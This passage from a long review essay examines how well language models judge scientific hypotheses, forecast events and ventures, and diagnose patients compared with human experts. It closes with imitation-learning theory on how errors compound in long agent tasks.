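A model can predict which ideas scientists will approve of without being able to predict which are true. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used experimental measurements to test for truth directly.

Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses of three kinds: that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, that certain cancer cells need a gene to grow, or that a genetic variant influences a trait. For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is about a drug's effect on one line of cancer cells, for example, the evidence might include the same drug's effect on other cells. The correct answer comes from a measurement the model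 has not seen.

Igoe and colleagues graded these probabilities by their Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability, and θᵢ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

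The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If hypotheses of some kind are true with probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating or by hedging.

The table also gives a measure of ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

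| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, trained on outcomes | 0.177 | 0.82 |

The two leading models ranked hypotheses well above chance but had worse Brier scores than the constant forecast. This can happen when probabilities are in the right order but too high or too low. A model that gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% would rank them perfectly, yet its Brier score would be 0.25, the same as for answering 50% every time.

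The leading models' probabilities were generally too low, perhaps partly because of the benchmark's design. Only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data showed a significant effect, and cancer cells needed the tested gene in about 10% of cases, but Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half were true. A model whose probabilities reflected how rarely drugs affect genes would therefore lose points. Claude Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. It did worse on the drug hypotheses (0.338) and growth hypotheses (0.292) than on genetic variants (0.202), where the source catalog consists mostly of significant associations.

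Ibis0 is Qwen3-30B trained on 32,000 hypotheses of each kind with their measured outcomes. The version in the table learned to output a probability directly. Two other versions used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (*p* − θ)², and scored 0.193 and 0.207. Some of the improvement came from learning that half the hypotheses were true, but that alone would not improve the ranking. The higher ranking score, 0.82 compared with 0.75 for Claude Opus 5, is better evidence that Ibis0 learned something about biology.

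When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of hypothesis and tested it on a third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the level of its probabilities, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Scientific Judge's skill carried over better, from computer science to physics. One possible reason is that scientists in different fields like similar things, such as broadly useful methods, whereas knowing how cancer cells respond to drugs reveals little about which genetic variants affect height.

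Scientific taste also includes choosing which experiment to run. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 experiments and tested ways of choosing which to reveal. The best methods estimated how much each experiment *x* would reduce uncertainty:

EIG(*x*) = *H*(now) − E[*H*(after *x*)]

*H* is entropy, measured in bits. A belief of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit and a belief of 80% has 0.72, so an experiment that moved a belief from 50% to 80% would provide 0.28 bits. The first experiment provided 0.155 bits on average when the method used Ibis0's beliefs and simulated outcomes. When a model was just asked to choose the experiment, it provided at most 0.062 bits, even when that model was Ibis0. But Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to measure the information gained, which may have favored the method. Belief moved toward the correct conclusion only slightly faster with the method than when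 Claude Opus 5 was asked to choose.

Models do well at designing experiments when they can see the results and try again. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, and measured how much computation they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the problems were fixed in advance, this result provides little evidence about whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

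### What pretraining left unused

Some of these gains took little training. Fine-tuning the small commercial model GPT-4.1-nano for one social science cost about $10. In psychology, leading models were right only about a third of the time, even though they had probably been trained on a lot of text about which journals are prestigious. The best fine-tuned model was right 85.5% of the time.

The way pretraining works may explain why it left so much of the record unused. A model predicts text from left to right, so if an article names its journal at the top, the model isn't trained to predict the journal from the idea. Citation counts are even harder to learn, because a paper's citations are scattered across the reference lists of many others. Fine-tuning puts the idea first and the journal or citation count after it, so the model has to learn how they are connected.

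However, the four-tier test understates how well the models could judge pitches before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues also showed models two management pitches at a time and asked which came from the higher tier. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. Pretraining had therefore taught the models a good deal about which ideas journals prefer, and fine-tuning partly taught them where the lines between tiers fell. GPT-5.4's result on citations also suggests that a strong model can pick up much of this signal without special training.

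Models do less well when the standard is the opinion of a small group of specialists. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals, on which researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

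### Approval as a substitute for truth

A judge trained on citations or journals might learn only which topics are fashionable and which authors are prestigious. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs of papers by the same computer science professor and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised the accuracy of their two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. An author's fame cannot explain why one of their papers gets more citations than another, so the results on same-professor pairs are good evidence that the models learned more than prestige.

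Gong and colleagues removed the names of authors and journals, but the text may still contain signs of a journal's prestige. Editors and reviewers at leading journals often make authors rewrite their theoretical framing, and a model could learn to recognize the resulting style. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done better if surface features revealed the tier. But an untrained model may not have learned which style goes with which tier.

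A better test used short statements of the idea instead of full pitches. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model evidently relied on more than the polish of the full pitch. The smaller one either depended on that polish or could not handle the new format.

Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Testing a judge on papers from the following year cannot detect a fashion that lasts longer than a year, and papers matched by topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. Scientific Judge also improved at predicting online attention to papers, from 78.1% to 86.3%, as one would expect if it had learned what is popular. It improved at predicting reviewers' scores for a machine learning conference too, from 76.8% to 88.5%, but those scores are still a form of approval, even though the reviewers had read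 more than the abstract.

Some evidence suggests that these judgments go out of date. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. Its lead over guessing was about a third smaller, although it also had a quarter fewer training examples. Gong and colleagues think that the standard had risen while the underlying signal lasted, because the older model rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. The older model still beat the expert majority, so at least some of what it had learned continued to apply.

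Even a lasting preference could be mistaken. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought that when competent critics agree about a work, their agreement can set a standard for everyone else. That may be enough for poetry, where it is hard to name another standard, but scientific claims can also be judged by whether they are true. Suppose an exciting but false finding collects 300 citations before anyone fails to reproduce it, while a sound paper from the same month collects 40. Scientific Judge is rewarded for choosing the false one, and more training on such pairs would make it do so more reliably.

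Citations carry some feedback from reality, because scientists who build on a method find out whether it works and tend to drop it if it doesn't. This can happen within weeks for a machine learning technique, but may never happen for a theory of management. Journal tiers carry less feedback, because nothing that happens after publication can change which journal accepted a paper. Gong and colleagues count this as an advantage because it isolates the editors' decision, which helps a model imitate editors but not learn when they were wrong. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit journals' documented bias toward incremental work and dominant paradigms. Citations and journal tiers also cover only research that somebody wrote up, so they contain little about ideas that failed.

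Researchers could test how much this matters by pairing well-known findings that failed to replicate with less cited findings that held up. If a judge trained on citations preferred the findings that failed, it would have learned to favor approval over truth. Neither group reports such a test.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for venture capital, grants and hiring, where institutions also have long records of their choices. A model trained on a company's job offers would learn whom the interviewers favored, but it would need measured outcomes, as Ibis0 had, to learn who does the job well.

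### Researchers who disagree

Scientists in the same field often want to pursue different ideas, so a judge trained on the field's collective record cannot represent all of their preferences. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to predict the choices of seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the model and 10 more to test it.

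Their method gives every proposal *P* a list of scores *s*(*P*) on six criteria, including novelty, generality and parsimony. In its simplest form, it predicts that a researcher will prefer proposal *A* to proposal *B* if

*w* · [*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)] > 0

where *w* lists how much weight the researcher gives to each criterion. The weights start at values meant to represent the whole field, and the 15 comparisons then adjust them. The method can also add rules for particular circumstances, such as valuing novelty only in certain kinds of proposal.

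The personalized predictions scored 0.693 and the field-wide predictions scored 0.680, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the researchers' more confident choices get more weight. With 70 test comparisons, the difference amounts to about one extra correct answer, so the study provides little evidence that personalizing helped on average.

Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them, so any single field-wide prediction for those five had to be wrong about one researcher. The personalized method predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five. It raised the number of correct predictions for one researcher from four to eight out of ten, but lowered it for the other from seven to six.

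Some of this disagreement may be noise, like the inconsistency of Goldberg's psychologists, and averaging it out would help. But researchers can also disagree because they value different things or make different bets about what will work, and this kind of disagreement is useful because it leads them to try different ideas. If many laboratories ranked proposals with the same judge, they would tend to reject the same ones, as the simulated firms did with applicants.

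## Forecasts, ventures and diagnoses against human experts

A model that predicts citations well may only have learned what scientists like. Business ventures, world events and illnesses allow a stricter test, because researchers can eventually compare judgments with actual outcomes. People still learn poorly from experience in these fields, because an investor follows few start-ups to the end and a general practitioner may see a particular rare disease only once in a career. But a researcher can collect many cases, give the same ones to people and models, and wait for the outcomes.

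In recent tests of this kind, models did about as well as the people or better. Not all of that success is due to imitation, since many of the systems also searched the news, combined several models or trained on past outcomes.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran such a test on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products before they go on sale. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.52 between models' and venture capitalists' ratings of start-up pitches, but both could have made the same errors. The Kickstarter study tested whose predictions were right.

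The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that launched after every model's training data ended. All the judges made their predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and the researchers archived them before learning the outcomes. The judges worked from summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and the amount raised so far.

Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons) and wrote a short analysis before each choice. A project's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three per person. Three investors with business-school training sorted the summaries on paper while being filmed, without AI or the internet.

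The main measure was the rank correlation. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of project *i*, and *n* is the number of projects, then without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
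| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and luck is more likely to inflate the top score among 19 models than the top score among three investors. However, most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole group's results. In a second test with 26 projects and no human judges, correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

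The format may have helped the models. Each model's ranking combined hundreds of separate choices, which removes some noise, while each investor sorted the projects only once. Nobody knows who judges Kickstarter projects best, but these investors were students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as banking and venture capital.

By another measure, the managers did as well as many of the leading models. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five and an average of 19% for five chosen at random. The managers evidently recognized the most popular products but could not rank the others.

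### What backers like

Money raised on Kickstarter shows that people wanted a product enough to pay for it, but not that the product works or that the company will survive. A gadget that raises $400,000 and never reaches its buyers still counts as a success. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that fundraising is an incomplete measure of how a venture performs. Predicting how much a venture will raise resembles predicting social norms, because the standard in both cases is what people think.

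Knowing that backers prefer objects to apps could have been enough to rank the projects fairly well. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, according to the amounts that Csaszar and colleagues list. A rule that only placed physical products above apps, websites and computer programs would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the amounts raised. This rule was chosen with hindsight, so it isn't a fair competitor, but a model trained on a lot of text about crowdfunding might well have learned the same preference.

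Kickstarter is a favorable case for learning from text. It keeps failed campaigns online along with the amounts they raised, so its record includes the failures that are usually underrepresented. A model can learn from thousands of campaign descriptions paired with their outcomes.

This test also comes closest to isolating what the models had learned. They worked from the summaries, without news searches, market prices or other forecasters' opinions. Their skill therefore came from pretraining and post-training, but the tournament included no base models, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reasoning had mixed effects. One version of Grok 4 did far better with it than without it, while DeepSeek's chat model beat its reasoning model.

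Csaszar and colleagues also compared the models' results with their scores on standard tests. Models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, tended to rank projects better. Scores on that exam accounted for about a third of the variation in how well the 19 models ranked projects, while scores on a test of broad knowledge accounted for almost none. They infer that foresight depends more on combining knowledge than on recalling it, though 19 models, many from the same families, are a small sample.

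### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of events. The platform Metaculus asks questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Developers enter bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave the eventual outcome a probability of *q* and the professionals gave it *p*, the bots' score against the professionals is

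100 ln(*q*/*p*)

The table shows the average score of a team of leading bots in each tournament with professionals. A score of −20 would mean, for example, that the bots gave the outcome a 50% chance when the professionals gave it 61%.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
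| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals were 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The gap and the *p*-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the table's last interval, so either side could be several points better. But the bots have improved too much since the second quarter of 2025 for chance to be a likely explanation.

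Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The average spring scores hide the fact that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that these bots usually combine a leading language model with a scaffold, a program that uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process. The bot that won in the spring used several news and research services and combined the results of repeated runs.

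Metaculus also enters its own bots, which all use nearly the same prompt as in 2024. The prompt contains second-hand feedback, since it includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. One of these simple bots came first in early 2025. In spring 2026 none made the top ten, although they used newer models.

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. After its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded from a survey that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

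It is less clear which part of the scaffold helps. Winning developers used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, but skilled developers may also do many other things better. Metaculus compared eleven bots that used the same model with different search arrangements, and the bots scored about the same. Having current information may therefore matter more than which service supplies it.

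### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported on a different competition. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions are about figures such as stock prices, and its market questions come from sites where people bet on events or publish forecasts.

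The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unusual events. The institute noted that the results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI beating them.

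Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas the AI systems have kept improving. It cites research showing that teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

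The two sides did not even answer the same market questions. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own error, measured as a Brier score, from each forecaster's:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 settled market questions, while the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220 on its own questions. The adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on one set of questions than on the other, but Dominus found that differences in the market's certainty had almost no effect on the superforecasters' score.

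### Forecasters who can see the price

ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A forecaster could repeat that price and do fairly well. To measure how well, Dominus used the benchmark's 100-point scale, which is

100 × (1 − √*B*)

where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. The table gives Dominus's figures for market questions in August 2026.

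| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same kind of runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The market price ten days later | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

In the institute's own runs, models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and even when they were, they did worse than if they had copied it. These are median results that include older models, and the runs lacked the research tools that the competing systems had. The results suggest that what a model learned from text is of little use on current events without recent news.

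Dominus then tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, since with so many tests some forecasters would look skilled by luck. This standard was stricter than copying the market price given in the prompt, because the test used the newer price from the day forecasts were due.

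Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the market when Dominus tested each without the correction, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these tests are justified because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored well on many of the same questions.

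A high score may also partly reflect copying of market prices. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus found that one of the leading anonymous entries was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. This does not prove copying, because half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would give similar answers to those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

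Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its explanations for its forecasts, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

A system that copies a market price relies on other people's judgment. Unlike imitation in pretraining, the copying happens when the system makes the forecast, and the judgment comes from people who lose money if they are wrong. This works well for interest rates, but no market sets a price on whether a particular applicant would be good at a job.

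Trading profits would be better evidence of independent skill, since agreeing with the market price earns nothing. Alexander met a founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But founders whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it.

### Judgment or research?

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) attributes the progress of AI systems mainly to the amount of research they can do. He writes that in half an hour a model can do research and analysis that would take him a week. One system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another question it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel.

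De Neufville thinks models' judgment is still generally worse than people's, because models lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. He considers this less important than he used to. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and a fast system can do more of the analysis.

This fits the ForecastBench results fairly well. It fits the Kickstarter tournament less well, since models and people read the same summaries there and the best models still outperformed the people. Imitation seems to have taught the models how to weigh information about a new product, but for current events they also needed a way to get the information. A model with search still uses what it learned from text to decide what to look for and how much an Ethiopian election result matters.

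Training on resolved questions may also contribute. Developers can reward a model for giving good probabilities on past questions with known answers, much as Igoe and colleagues did with biological experiments. ForecastBench allows such training. The company Torchcast, which had the top three entries on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The leaderboard ranks complete systems, so it does not measure how much each of these steps adds.

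An informative experiment would test the same model on new questions under four conditions: alone, with a fixed packet of news, with free access to search, and after training on resolved questions. Market prices would have to stay hidden in all four. The first two conditions would show how well the model forecasts from its own knowledge and from supplied news, and the last two would show how much search and direct feedback add.

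### Diagnosis, one test at a time

Models get better text from medicine than from most fields, because case reports often give the symptoms, the test results and the final diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system the company described in *Science* on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO diagnoses patients step by step (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). In simulated cases, it asks questions and orders tests before it commits to a diagnosis.

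In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO as a panel of AI doctors that propose diagnoses, debate them and check the result. The system also compares the expected value of each test with its price. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

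Whether doctors can consult references affects how fair the comparison is. When Microsoft presented an earlier version in 2025, it compared the system with 21 generalists who could not consult books, search engines or colleagues. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the generalists diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly, while the system diagnosed 85%. Going by the newer figures, access to references seems to close some of the gap but leave most of it. But as 박 notes, a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team, neither of which the study tested.

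The journal's cases might also overstate the ability of a model that learned from journals. Physicians like to publish surprising cases, so a model trained on their reports could expect rare diseases too often, and this mistake would raise its score on a test full of rare diseases. The journal also publishes the diagnoses, and the model may have been trained on some of them. The emergency cases are evidence against both explanations, because they were more typical and came from hospital admissions.

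Most of the skill seems to come from the underlying language models. The physician Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, credits them with the "heavy lifting" and says the panel arrangement raises accuracy further. A study published in *Science* in April 2026 supports this view. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency cases. For one patient, it correctly suspected that a history of lupus explained the symptoms. Neither study shows how much of this skill came from pretraining and how much from later training.

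A correct diagnosis is also only part of good care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system in a Boston hospital, where a wrong or unnecessary test could delay treatment or do harm.

### What nobody has scored yet

All of the ventures and most of the forecasts had quick results. The last of the 30 Kickstarter campaigns closed four weeks after the predictions, and Metaculus's spring questions resolved within months. A company that enters a new market may wait ten years to learn whether the decision was wise, and by then the model it consulted will be obsolete. Testing a current model on old decisions does not solve this problem, because its training data probably includes the outcomes. Researchers could instead test a historical model such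 as talkie on business decisions from the 1930s, but talkie is far weaker than the leading models.

Decisions also require conditional forecasts. De Neufville observes that a single probability is of little use to someone who needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. A manager considering a price cut wants two forecasts, one for cutting prices and one for keeping them, but only the forecast for the option chosen can be checked against what happens.

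Even accurate forecasts can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that 40 of 50 struggling companies cut their prices, but only 10 of 50 healthy ones do. Cutting prices raises a struggling company's chance of survival from 30% to 40%, and a healthy company's from 80% to 90%. Of the 50 companies that cut prices, 25 survive (40 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9), or 50%. Of the 50 that don't, 35 survive (10 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.8), or 70%.

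A forecaster who knew only whether a company had cut its prices would do best to forecast 50% and 70%, and would score well in a tournament. A manager who treated these forecasts as advice would keep prices high, although cutting them helps every company. A model that learns from records of what companies did can make the same mistake. Researchers could detect this mistake by choosing at random which companies cut their prices, as a clinical trial does with drugs, but few companies would agree to take part.

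Some decisions change the outcome in ways that a forecast can't test unless someone acts on it. The success of a merger depends partly on how well the buyer runs the combined company, and competitors may react to the merger. If many investors followed the same model's rankings, the top-ranked ventures would get more money and might succeed because of it, making the rankings self-fulfilling, like the physician's typhoid predictions.

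Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines", simulations in which models could practice strategy as robots practice in simulated physics. They note that language models already outperform people in simpler business simulations with fixed payoffs. Engineers can check simulated physics against a falling object, but a simulated competitor behaves as its designers think a competitor would. A model that practiced against it would get immediate feedback, but that feedback would reflect the designers' beliefs about markets.

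## Acting in situations nobody has written about

Most of the tests so far asked for a judgment about a case that somebody else had prepared. A wrong prediction about one Kickstarter project did not make the next project harder to judge. An agent that carries out a task, however, has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Suppose an agent negotiating an office lease by email misstates the floor area, and the landlord's replies now rely on the wrong figure. Competent negotiators would rarely get into this situation, so the agent has few examples of how to handle it that it could imitate.

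### How small errors add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell analyzed this problem for machines that learn by copying an expert, and tested their solutions on a racing game and Mario Bros. A good driver stays on the track, so recordings of good driving show little about how to get back from the grass. A learner that drifts onto the grass is therefore likely to make more mistakes.

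*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the wrong action with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the learner's expected total penalty over *T* steps would exceed the expert's by at most *T*ε. Because mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations, the excess can be as large as *T*²ε.

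With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra cost is at most 1 if mistakes have no lasting effect. If they do, the bound is 100, the most that 100 steps can cost. A learner reaches this bound if it always gets the first step wrong and can never recover. If it would get the other 99 steps right from the expert's position, its error rate is only 1%, but it still incurs the full cost at every step.

The result is milder when the errors are spread evenly. A learner with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has gone wrong by step *t* with probability 1 − 0.99^*t*. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 37 steps of a 100-step task off course. Greater accuracy helps, but long tasks remain a problem. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the average number of steps spent off course, from 4.9 to 18.8.

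### Asking the expert

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, trains the learner on the expert's corrections for situations the learner gets into. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each point in the attempt. A driving expert, for example, would give the correct steering for each moment the learner spent on the grass. The learner trains on the old and new examples together, tries again, and repeats the process.

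The extra cost is then at most

*uT*ε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always get back on course at a cost of 3, the bound for the same 100 steps would be 3 instead of 100. If one mistake wrecks the car, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

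A fixed body of text cannot supply new examples when a learner needs them. An archive of emails shows how negotiators followed up on their own messages, but not what they would have written after the agent's mistake about the floor area. Post-training fills part of this gap, because people or programs can respond to what the model itself wrote. For a task with hundreds of steps, however, an expert would have to follow the agent through all of them. The expert may also be wrong. A recruiter who corrected an agent's every move would make it imitate the recruiter more closely, including any mistaken belief that a firm handshake is the sign of a good candidate.

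### When the drift stays small

The quadratic growth is not inevitable, even if the learner cannot ask anyone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it disappears under four conditions:

- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the same kind that pretraining uses.
- It uses the same adjustable numbers at every step.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.
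- Some setting of the learner's numbers would reproduce the expert exactly.

Given *n* recordings of the expert, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *R* is the largest total reward that one attempt can earn, and |Π| is the number of different ways of behaving that the learner could acquire. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* equals *T*, so the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* and not *T*².

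Foster and colleagues analyze whole attempts instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert would choose differently at least once during an attempt. Until they first disagree they are in the same situations, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner loses nothing on an attempt without a disagreement and at most *R* on any other, so its expected loss is at most *R*ρ. The logarithmic loss adds up the penalties over an entire recording, and they show that training on it limits ρ regardless of how long the recordings are. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a learner that still had a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps would have a ρ of 63%.

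Language models meet the first two conditions, but human writing does not meet the third, since people continue the same text in different ways. When experts vary like this, the number of recordings needed can grow with *T*² in the worst case, even if the learner can question the expert. It grows only with *T* if no single action makes much difference to the final result. The fourth condition probably fails as well, because writers act on information that is not in the text, such as what a client said on the phone. Some mismatches between what the writer knows and what the text contains make the losses grow faster with length again.

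The experimental results were similarly mixed. Learners that copied a walking figure or a player of an Atari game did no worse on longer attempts. In the task closest to language, closing a series of brackets in the right order, learners did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complicated expert, which is harder to copy.

They also found that asking an expert can help for reasons unrelated to length. An apprentice cook might need years to copy a chef's seasoning, but could quickly learn to taste the soup and correct it. The apprentice can learn this by asking the chef about badly seasoned soups, but not by only watching the chef, whose soups never need correcting.

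### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even without drift. An agent that completes 80% of repairs will complete all four in a set 41% of the time if the repairs are independent. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend comparing an agent's actual success with this kind of prediction. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, its earlier work may be making its later work harder.

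In a test called ChainSWE, agents tried to fix 304 software problems arranged in 100 chains. They fixed 58.9% of the problems when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on problems that the same agents could solve from correct code. Imitation may not explain all of this drop, since a human programmer who took over the damaged code might struggle too.

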